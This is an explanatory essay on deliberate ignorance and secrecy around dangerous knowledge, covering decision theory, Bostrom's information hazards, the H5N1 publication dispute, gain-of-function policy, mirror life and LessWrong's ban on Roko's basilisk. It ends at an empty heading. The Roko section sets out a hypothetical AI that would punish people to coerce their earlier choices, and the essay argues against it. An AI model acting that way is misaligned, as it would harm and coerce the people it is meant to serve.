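# Deliberate ignorance and secrecy in biosecurity and AI safety

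## When knowing or telling can do harm

Deliberate ignorance is the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge that one could have. Withholding is the choice not to tell others what one knows. Both come up in fields where a true finding can help someone do damage, including biosecurity, which aims to prevent harm from dangerous pathogens, and AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from powerful artificial intelligence. Much of the research in both fields is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used for protection or attack. For example, a study of what makes a virus spread may guide a vaccine programme or a weapons programme.

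Scientists usually treat publication as close to a duty, because other people can check and correct only what they can read. Secrecy prevents that checking and correction, and loses the trust that comes with them. People have argued over whether secrecy was worth this loss in the cases of two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012, a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk that the online forum LessWrong banned in 2010, and findings that AI laboratories kept back in 2026. The theory behind these arguments comes partly from psychology and decision theory and partly from a philosopher's catalogue of harmful truths.

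### Not investigating, not using, not telling

The term "deliberate ignorance" comes from psychology. Hertwig and Engel (2016) define it in *Homo Ignorans* as "the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge". They argue that such choices are common and serve real functions, although psychologists had paid them little attention.

Their definition covers two different acts. A woman whose relative has Huntington's disease may decline the genetic test that would show whether she carries the gene. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, treats this refusal to investigate as the standard case. A juror told to disregard inadmissible testimony must avoid using something she already knows, which is harder. Kornhauser notes evidence that people who try to ignore a fact are still partly influenced by it, and for this reason drug researchers prefer procedures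 that prevent them from learning the information in the first place.

People choose ignorance for several reasons. The woman who declines the test may want to spare herself distress. An orchestra that holds auditions behind a screen wants fairer judgments. Ignorance can also give someone an advantage over an opponent. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer swerve in time, so an opponent who sees the blindfold has good reason to give way. In dangerous research, by contrast, the researcher chooses ignorance to keep the answer from other people, and would gladly know it if nobody else could get it.

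When information is withheld, one person decides and others stay ignorant. Kornhauser's example is the double-blind drug trial, in which the experimenter keeps doctors, patients and data analysts from knowing who received the drug. He counts this as deliberate ignorance by a group, which is reasonable for a trial because the patients agree beforehand not to know and the blinding ends when the trial does. When a laboratory keeps a finding from the public, the public has made no such agreement, and the secrecy often has no end date.

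For that reason, a justification for staying ignorant oneself does not also justify withholding knowledge from others. The woman who declines the test bears most of the loss herself and can change her mind later. People outside a laboratory cannot judge the value of a finding, or ask for it, if they do not know it exists. Whoever withholds it therefore owes them reasons they could accept, for example that the finding endangers them or someone else, and that someone other than its owner has reviewed that claim. Not investigating can also deprive the public, perhaps of a treatment, but it leaves everyone else as free to investigate as before.

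### The value of free information

The ordinary presumption in favour of knowing has a mathematical form. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the proof to a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone about to bet on a horse can work out one probability from a single fact about the jockey and another from everything she knows. Ayer asked why she should bet on the second, since each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that using the fuller evidence has the higher expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had already written a similar proof in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the result independently in 1954.

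The proof compares two sums. Let P(E) be the probability that an observation gives the result E, and let U(a, E) be the expected utility of an act *a* given that result.

- Deciding now is worth the maximum, over all acts *a*, of Σ P(E) × U(a, E), because one act has to serve for every result.
- Looking first is worth Σ P(E) × (the maximum over *a* of U(a, E)), because the agent can pick the best act for each result separately.

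The second quantity can never be smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income can impose one tax regime on all fifty American states or give each state the regime that suits it best. Tailored regimes produce at least as much income in every state, so they produce at least as much in total. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's blunter version: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

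The result depends on conditions that Ahmed and Salow set out. Looking must require no money or time, and it must not make the agent miss other opportunities. It may change her beliefs, but it must not affect any event on which the success of her acts depends. She must also revise her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow think that even a person acting alone can be better off not looking. Their example is a clock without markings, whose hand can point in any of sixty directions. A quick glance narrows the position to three neighbouring ones. If the true position is odd, two of those three are even, and vice versa, so the glance always makes the wrong answer look twice as likely as the right one. Someone who can bet on odd or even, paying 60 cents for a prize of one dollar, will therefore buy the losing bet every time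 she glances. She can foresee this, so she should not look. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Wheeler argues for another kind of exception, which arises when a person can give only a range of probabilities for an event, not a single figure. Neither kind of exception matters much for dangerous research, where the trouble comes from other people.

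### When knowledge can leak

Suppose an act is worth 10 if it is safe and −20 if it is unsafe, each with probability one half, and not acting is worth 0. Acting without testing has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5, so a sensible agent does nothing and gets 0. With a perfect test, she acts if the result is "safe" and gains 10, and refrains if it is "unsafe" and gets 0, for an average of 5. The test is therefore worth 5, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

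Now suppose that an "unsafe" result reveals a danger that other people could exploit. The result leaks with probability *q*, and a leak causes a loss of 200. Since the result is "unsafe" half the time, the expected loss is ½ × *q* × 200, or 100*q*, and the test is now worth 5 − 100*q*. That is 4 at a leak risk of 1%, zero at 5%, and −5 at 10%. She should therefore leave the question alone if the leak risk is above 5%, even though the test is perfect and free to run, and investigate if the risk is lower.

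Savage's remark does not help her here. She can ignore the result, but that does not stop a thief or a careless colleague from passing it on. Wheeler reports the traditional defence of Good's principle, which is that every apparent exception hides a cost of learning, and the risk of a leak can be counted as such a cost. The theorem then still holds, but she can no longer assume that looking is free, so she cannot use the theorem to conclude that she should run the test.

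Knowledge can sometimes harm its holder even if its content never leaks, because a rival may respond to the mere fact that she has it. Wheeler retells a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, in which two players do not know which of two equally likely situations they are in. While both are ignorant, the second player's best move is a cautious one, the first player can safely cooperate with it, and each receives 2. If the second player learns the situation and the first player knows that she has, she will always do better with a move suited to that situation. The first player foresees this and switches to a defensive choice, which leaves the second player with 1.5 at most.

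The 5% threshold depends on these numbers. If a leak causes 2,000 in harm, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same result without access to it, raises the threshold. With an even chance that another group would have caused the same harm anyway, a leak adds only 100 on average and the threshold is 10%. If the result would also help other people protect themselves, to the value of 20 on average, looking is worthwhile up to a leak risk of 25%. If the 200 in harm falls on strangers and the investigator counts only her own gains, she will run the test at any *q*.

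The leak rate *q* can also vary. Bostrom suggests that military secrets may leak faster the further a country is ahead of its rivals, perhaps because nobody can keep a secret for much more than one generation of weapons. If so, a leading power that hurries may gain no lasting advantage and only speed both sides towards more destructive arms. On that view, the laboratory with the largest lead should assume the highest leak rate.

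Researchers can eliminate the risk of a leak from their own work only by not investigating. Once a result exists, other measures can only reduce the risk or the damage. With redaction, researchers publish a conclusion without the methods or data behind it. With controlled access, they share the withheld details only with vetted people who need them, but any of those people could leak the result. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 4.9% with five people and 5.9% with six. That added risk has to be weighed against any benefit of giving the sixth person access.

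### Bostrom's typology of information hazards

The example treats "harm from a leak" as a single number. Bostrom's paper examines what that harm might consist of. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information, whose dangers are mostly obvious.

Nick Bostrom classifies each information hazard both by how the information travels and by what harm it does. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because specific details carry the danger. By its effect, it may also be an enemy hazard, if it strengthens a particular adversary, or a development hazard, if it would endanger people regardless of who their rivals are.

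An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb might be enough to guide a capable team, and every other team learns from a successful test that the effort can succeed. This limits what redaction can achieve, including in the H5N1 case, because an editor can cut the methods from a paper but readers still learn that the result is possible.

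An attention hazard is the risk that pointing to a dangerous idea makes someone more likely to use it, even if people already know it. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm. Defenders who talk mainly about viral attacks shorten that search, and the better they identify their own weak points, the more their discussion helps the adversary. Clumsy suppression also draws attention to an idea. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Critics of LessWrong later said that its ban on Roko's basilisk had drawn attention to the idea in much the same way.

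Information can also do harm in ways that are easier to overlook. In a template hazard, people copy a pattern of behaviour, often without noticing, as a teenager may pick up habits from a bad role model. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. For example, able academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, which may leave an important question without good researchers. Bostrom also describes evocation hazards, in which a vivid description provokes reactions that a dry one would not.

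Bostrom groups the hazards by effect into harms from adversaries, harms to social organisation and markets, harms through irrationality and error, harms to valuable states and activities, harms from information technology, and harms from development in general. What he calls a knowing-too-much hazard can be deadly. After Stalin's wife Nadezhda Alliluyeva died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials gave the cause as appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later condemned them to death in a trial that was supposedly about something else. An information-burying hazard arises when irrelevant material hides what matters, as when defence lawyers give the prosecution so many documents that it cannot find the incriminating ones before the trial. Bostrom illustrates the spoiler hazard with his father, who used to avoid the news so that he could watch a football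 match after work, and his grandfather, who had seen the match live and could never resist dropping hints.

### Does the typology license silence?

The closing discussion of Bostrom's paper is more cautious about secrecy than readers sometimes assume. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may so far exceed its harms that society still gathers and shares too little of it, and because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. When some response is necessary, the alternatives to a ban include reducing funding for a line of research, choosing a better format for the information, and, if the danger comes from knowing only half the facts, publishing the rest.

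He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people inside a secret world draw status from their access and so tend to see publication as a threat. But he also gives an example in which openness seems to have hampered deliberation. A study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee found that members voiced less dissent once detailed transcripts of their meetings became public.

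Bostrom ends with two possible policies and does not choose between them. One is to decide, field by field, which knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede. Outsiders would take part in these decisions because scholars overrate their own subjects. The other is a firm commitment to free inquiry. He thinks the strongest argument for the second may itself be an information hazard, namely that if people allow convenient exceptions to norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting, the norms may not survive. He leaves the question of how to turn any of this into policy for other work.

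A serious objection to Bostrom's list of information hazards is that people can use it to excuse almost any secrecy. The list includes embarrassment hazards and competitiveness hazards, so a company with a faulty product can describe its silence as caution. The definition requires only that information *may* cause harm, which is true of almost any fact. Bostrom says at the outset that he will not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits. He also gives no rule for deciding what to withhold, and outsiders can hardly test a claim of hazard while the evidence for it stays secret.

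Bostrom could answer that naming a type of hazard only begins the argument for secrecy. Someone who claims a data hazard has to say which adversary lacks the details and how long that adversary would need to work them out. Someone who claims an attention hazard has to say how many people already discuss the idea and whether a ban would bring in more. Ordinary decision theory supplies the missing rule for when a hazard justifies silence. In the leak example, the same hazard justifies it at a leak risk of 10% but not at 1%. The typology also supplies arguments against secrecy. It covers the appeal that a ban gives to a dull book, and the damage to markets when one party knows what the other does not, which would include harm to the buyers of the company's faulty product.

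I find no better defence than this one, and it protects the typology better than it protects the public. 

The person who wants to keep a finding secret usually also supplies the estimates used to decide. In the leak example, two honest people who put the leak risk at 2% and at 8% reach opposite decisions, and nobody outside the laboratory can tell which of them is right. Estimates can be biased in either direction, because researchers overrate the value of their own field and people who keep secrets overrate the value of secrecy. Someone who can see the details and has no stake in the answer should therefore judge the estimate. This person might also leak the finding, but at the rates above that adds only about one percentage point to the risk, much less than the six-point gap between the two estimates.

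## The dispute over publishing two H5N1 bird flu studies

In 2011 two teams of virologists completed papers on whether H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, could come to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both after a panel it convened in 2006 had asked for such experiments. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the panel looked closely at laboratory safety, but one member recalled that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

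### What the teams asked and found

In *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*, Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012) complained that official advice on H5N1 rested largely on expert opinion. Some experts thought an H5N1 pandemic unlikely because only other flu subtypes had caused one before. Fouchier's team wanted to find out whether H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals and whether it would remain as dangerous if it did. A positive answer would give governments reason to plan for more deaths and to stamp out poultry outbreaks faster. Kawaoka's team investigated the same question about transmission.

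Both teams obtained modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human infections with natural H5N1, and 340 of those people (59%) had died. The true death rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. The 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people with a fatality rate usually estimated at a few per cent. A virus with even a tenth of H5N1's apparent lethality would therefore be a disaster if it spread as easily as ordinary flu.

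Neither team had shown that it had made such a virus. Results in ferrets may not apply to people, and the teams had not designed their experiments to measure how easily the viruses spread or how severe an illness they caused. Kawaoka reported that his virus killed none of the infected ferrets and that existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's descriptions of his virus changed over the following winter, which later affected the decision to publish.

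### From redaction to full publication

In October 2011 the manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. On 21 November, after more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended redacting the methods and data and sharing them only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction. In 2005 it had cleared papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus for publication in full.

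The board's advice was not binding, but the government adopted it and announced it in December. The members explained their reasoning in a statement included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the details could help a person, organisation or government to make a similar virus for harmful purposes, and that this danger exceeded the benefits of full publication. One member, Arturo Casadevall, had at first feared a slippery slope towards censorship, but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. The board also worried that detailed papers might draw more laboratories into the field and so lead to accidents. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier and 38 other flu researchers announced a 60-day suspension of experiments of this type. The halt lasted about a year,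 according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then convened 22 people, most of them flu researchers, in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They preferred to publish the studies in full after a delay to review safety and explain the work to the public. They thought laboratories that monitor wild viruses needed the details. They also doubted that redaction would work, since the teams had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what an editor had removed.

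The plan for controlled access failed mainly because too many people had a good claim to the details. Fouchier and colleagues listed sixteen countries and territories where H5N1 had recently infected people or animals, and added international reference laboratories, vaccine and drug companies, and research groups that might unknowingly create a dangerous variant. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the details, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak is about 15% with sixteen recipients and 63% with a hundred. A shorter list would have excluded some of the countries whose outbreaks supplied the viruses. Those countries had only just accepted an international agreement to share virus samples in return for benefits such as vaccines. NIH director Francis Collins also told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick system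 for selective release.

When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, its only choices in practice were full publication or none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific corrections. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority held that Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did appear to be both. It also doubted the promised benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance could not catch a fast-spreading strain in time. Both groups still wanted a working system of controlled access. Several members, including the acting chair Paul Keim, said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access for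 these papers, so not all 12 votes for Fouchier's paper were endorsements of unrestricted publication.

### Was the second decision sound?

The board had new information in March, including unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. Fouchier's account of his own results had also changed. Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, compared his public statements. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier said the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and *New Scientist* reported that it killed ferrets that caught it through the air. On 29 February 2012, he said that it spread poorly and that ferrets infected through the air did not become severely ill. He blamed the press for the earlier impression. But Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read the original manuscript, said it had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal.

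David Relman, who voted against publication, said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the original manuscript remained confidential. The secrecy kept them from checking and correcting claims about the fact most relevant to the risk.

Michael Osterholm, another dissenter, wrote in a letter of 12 April, leaked to *Nature*, that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". According to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, he complained that the speakers included flu researchers with an interest in the decision, while the organisers had not invited the disinterested scientists he proposed or anyone from front-line surveillance. He also called the classified security briefing useless. Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible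 for the board, disagreed with his account.

Osterholm's charge weakens the vote as evidence that publication was safe, but it does not prove that the board reached the wrong decision, and the members did question Fouchier at length. The conflict of interest also extended beyond the speakers. The NIH had funded the research and managed the board, and several members depended on NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that the thought of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but he said he had followed his conscience in voting for both papers.

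In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) accepted the recommendations on the government's behalf. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. The Dutch government had treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a licence before sending the revised version to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court, arguing that the rules exempted basic research. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

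### What publication changed

By the time the board first met, Fouchier had described his results in Malta, and reporters had published the main finding and outlined the approach. In *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Butler quotes Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert and critic of such research, who thought restriction would achieve little because many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Redaction could therefore protect only the exact details, and only from people who had not already seen them.

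Both sides said that others could easily repeat the work. Casadevall took this as a reason to withhold the details, while Fouchier's team said it made withholding them pointless. The team's argument held for experienced virologists, who gained little from the full papers, and for amateurs, who could not have used them. Casadevall's held for people with enough skill to follow the details but not enough to work them out, and the extra danger came from this group. Neither side estimated how many such people there were or how many of them might want to cause a pandemic.

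The benefits are easier to trace, though modest. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled an inventory of genetic changes for laboratories that monitor H5N1, drawing partly on similar research. Stacey Schultz-Cherry and colleagues argued in the journal *mBio* in 2014 that such findings helped experts decide which wild viruses to develop candidate vaccines against. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in *PLOS Medicine* the same year that safer experiments could supply much of the same knowledge. Laboratories can look for the changes in the inventory only if someone collects samples and sequences them quickly, which was the weakness the minority had pointed out. The two papers are not known to have prevented any outbreak.

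No one has publicly traced an attack or a laboratory outbreak to the two studies in the fourteen years since publication. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe. If publication had created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of fourteen years without one would still be about 87%. The record counts against the most alarming forecasts of 2012, but it is consistent with both a negligible risk and a 1% annual risk of a pandemic, which no one would accept.

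The delay did have one useful result, a policy that the government issued on 29 March while the NSABB was meeting. It required federal agencies to identify worrying projects and monitor them from the start. The board had recommended this kind of early reporting in 2007, but scientists had resisted it as cumbersome.

### A botulinum sequence kept secret

Withholding details worked more as intended in a 2013 case, when far fewer people had seen them. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from an infant with botulism produced an apparently new toxin, which they called type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat them with antitoxins suited to each type. The available antitoxins failed against type H in the California tests, so the researchers withheld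 its genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin that worked.

This was a better argument for secrecy than the one about H5N1, because it was based on the lack of a specific defence and included an end point for the secrecy. But its central claim was mistaken. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in December 2014. In June 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC reported that the toxin partly resembled the familiar type A, and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it completely. Hospitals already had that antitoxin as an ingredient of the standard treatment.

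The correction came about twenty months after the announcement, and the sequence was secret for about fourteen of them. If it had been public, other specialists could have noticed early that it resembled type A and suggested the decisive test. They would still have needed the toxin itself, which few laboratories may handle and which was hard to study because the same bacteria also produced large amounts of type B toxin. Secrecy therefore probably delayed the correction by some months, with fourteen as a reasonable upper limit. A second laboratory could have repeated the antitoxin test in confidence before the researchers decided to withhold anything, which would have exposed the mistake without any risk from publication.

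### Choosing not to run the experiment

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to Collins, the pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a further review for the riskiest proposals. In February 2019, *Science* revealed that reviewers had cleared new flu work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The government had not announced the approvals or published the reasoning behind them, so outsiders could not judge whether the new review was any stricter.

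President Trump ordered a broader halt in May 2025. Federal agencies suspended funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and began to write a permanent policy. About 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, were still suspended in September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a measure against pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

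The United States Government (2026) completed the permanent policy on 20 July. The policy bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society could follow. Two of the outcomes are greater transmissibility and a wider range of hosts, so a proposal like Fouchier's or Kawaoka's would almost certainly fail today. Another is reconstructing an extinct pathogen, such as the 1918 flu virus. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must confirm that it will not. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

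The policy counts "an information hazard" among the possible harms to society, so officials can refuse an experiment because of what people might learn from it, even if no pathogen would escape. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the ban the first explicit one of its kind.

Even some scientists who want stricter rules dislike the wording. Lipsitch, who has long argued for such rules, said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports his complaint, since it bans the seven kinds of research outright yet includes a footnote on weighing any contribution to medical treatments against the harm. The American Society for Microbiology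 objects that the broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The ban covers only federal money, so private funders and foreign governments can still pay for the same experiments. In that case, the United States would still face part of the risk without gaining the knowledge.

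In late 2026 the policy is formally in force, but much depends on guidance from agencies. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it, which ended on 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, which end on 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until each agency has issued its guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* likewise keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

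### Mirror life

The policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might not be able to control it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that there was no danger.

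Several of the signatories had worked towards synthetic or mirror cells, so they were arguing against their own research interests, unlike many of the speakers in the H5N1 dispute. They also acted early, when they thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and no group had a finished organism or paper to defend. Their warning created an attention hazard by publicizing a possible weapon. They could reasonably accept this risk because such a large project would need many skilled people, and scientists could not choose to avoid a danger they had never heard of.

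Many biologists agree that no one should make a mirror cell, which the synthetic biologist John Glass calls "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). They disagree about how much related work to give up. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce on their own, and some may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But each advance in making larger mirror molecules also brings a mirror cell closer. Some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror-life research (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*), while others think a ban would be premature. As of September 2026, no government had prohibited the research by law.

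## LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk

The scientists who warned about mirror life publicised a danger so that others would avoid it. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, by contrast, deleted a post about another supposed danger and banned users from discussing it. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. That July, a user called Roko argued there that a future AI might punish people who had failed to help create it, and that those who had heard the argument were the most likely targets. People later called the idea Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

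### The argument

Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Roko's post criticized that proposal.

1. People will one day build an extremely powerful AI that pursues these idealised human values.
2. Such an AI could prevent enormous harm, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
3. People who knew of the threats to humanity's survival would have given more money to reduce them if they had expected punishment for holding back.
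4. The AI would therefore adopt a policy of punishing those who knew and did not give everything they could spare.
5. The threat can influence only people who foresee it, so the AI would single out those who had thought about the argument.

Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI. Many later accounts reversed his conclusion and presented the argument as a reason to donate to AI research. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, corrected them in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) and noted that nobody had cited a case of someone using the argument to raise money.

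The AI would have to influence choices that people made before it existed. Roko thought this possible because of a puzzle in decision theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard account, evaluates a choice only by its effects. It recommends defecting, which pays more whatever the other player does. But a player who faces an exact copy of herself knows that both will make the same choice, so she can get only $10 or $1 and should cooperate. Yudkowsky had devised timeless decision theory, which gives this answer. Roko applied the same reasoning to players separated in time. If someone today can predict the AI's policy accurately, that policy affects her choice even though the AI does not exist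 yet.

### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and cannot change what they did, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would not punish anyone. Roko's AI would instead choose the policy that is best to have, but a policy of punishment does badly by that standard too. Suppose a person's help is worth B to the AI, punishing her uses resources worth C, and she gives in to the threat with probability *p*. If she would not have helped otherwise, the policy's expected value is *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C. If she would never give in, *p* is zero and the AI only loses C, so it has no reason to threaten her.

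The formula also assumes that she can tell a real threat from a bluff. She cannot inspect the program of an AI that does not exist, so her decision can depend only on what she imagines it will do. The AI then receives *p* × B whether or not it ever punishes anyone, and it avoids C each time it spares someone who refused. A real threat would require each side to have detailed, reliable knowledge of how the other reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set up such blackmail even on purpose.

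The argument also conflicts with the AI's supposed benevolence, since torture violates the human values the AI is meant to pursue. *Roko's basilisk*, on the critical website RationalWiki, quotes a statement in which Yudkowsky put the probability of a friendly AI behaving this way at about zero. He added that if he had expected a design to do so, he would have built a different AI.

These objections defeat Roko's argument as he stated it, but they do not prove that every variant fails. In 2015, decision theorists still had no general proof that the newer theories resist blackmail. Yudkowsky later said he deleted the post because he worried about unknown variants.

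### The deletion and the attention it drew

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers, partly in capital letters, not to think in detail about AIs that might blackmail them. He said he was banning the post to keep it from giving people "horrible nightmares" or giving distant AIs a motive to carry out their threats. He doubted that anyone knew enough to create that motive and wrote that the obvious policy was to ignore such blackmail. He then deleted the post and the discussion below it, including his own short refutation.

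A few months later an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki. The account grew into a separate article and remained the main public source for years. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and in November the webcomic *xkcd* joked about it. LessWrong users discussed the comic in the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, where one guessed, surely far too low, that Yudkowsky's reaction had brought the idea to perhaps a hundred more people. Another suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for AI safety. In October 2015 Bensinger announced that the ban was no longer in effect. By 2020 the idea was "basically a meme" for mocking LessWrong, according to the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020).

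The ban clearly failed to prevent an attention hazard, but it is weaker evidence that suppression fails in general. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, citing a Reddit technology forum that automatically removed posts about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky removed a post that many people had already read, and he announced the removal in an angry comment. A silent deletion might have attracted less interest, though it would have given users no chance to object.

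### Did LessWrong believe the argument?

Critics took the ban as proof that people on LessWrong accepted Roko's reasoning. David Auerbach, who wrote the *Slate* article, described them as "freaked out" by it. He argued that the idea was dangerous to anyone committed to timeless decision theory, and that some members were committed to it, though he did not think Yudkowsky expected the AI to appear.

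Yudkowsky later gave a different explanation on Reddit. He said he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would harm its readers had promptly posted it in public. He also said the post resembled a large class of other ideas, some of which might be dangerous and none of which would benefit anyone. With no benefit to weigh against a possible harm, he thought the likelihood of the harm did not matter.

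Yudkowsky's 2010 comment partly supports both his account and his critics'. His advice to ignore blackmail shows that he already rejected Roko's conclusion. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligent AIs a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things", so critics had good reason to think he saw some danger in the post. They had much less reason to think that LessWrong users in general accepted Roko's argument. Bensinger says that other users promptly rejected it, and nobody has produced evidence that many accepted it. The critics could not easily have known this, because Yudkowsky had deleted the discussion in which users rejected the argument.

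Yudkowsky later reasoned that an idea with no benefits is not worth even a tiny risk. That would justify deleting the post if deletion had no downsides, but the ban had several, including the publicity and the loss of the replies. He came to call the removal "a huge mistake".

### Were readers harmed?

The ban would have been easier to defend if the post had seriously distressed people. The earliest evidence of distress is Roko's remark that one person at the Singularity Institute, then the name of Yudkowsky's organisation, had terrible nightmares about the idea. That report is second-hand and the person is anonymous. Some commenters later recalled an anxiety-prone person, possibly the same person, who was extremely upset, and others remembered talk of severe reactions.

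The story grew as people repeated it. A newspaper reported a rumour that one reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia's article then credited Yudkowsky with saying that several readers had, although none of the three sources it cited contained such a statement. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute, mentions a member of the wider community who wrote about the basilisk, among other dark subjects, some months before dying by suicide. That does not show that the idea contributed to the death. The evidence suggests that the idea badly frightened a few people, but nobody has established how many, and the ban made it harder to find out on the forum.

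### A ban on the idea is also a ban on the refutation

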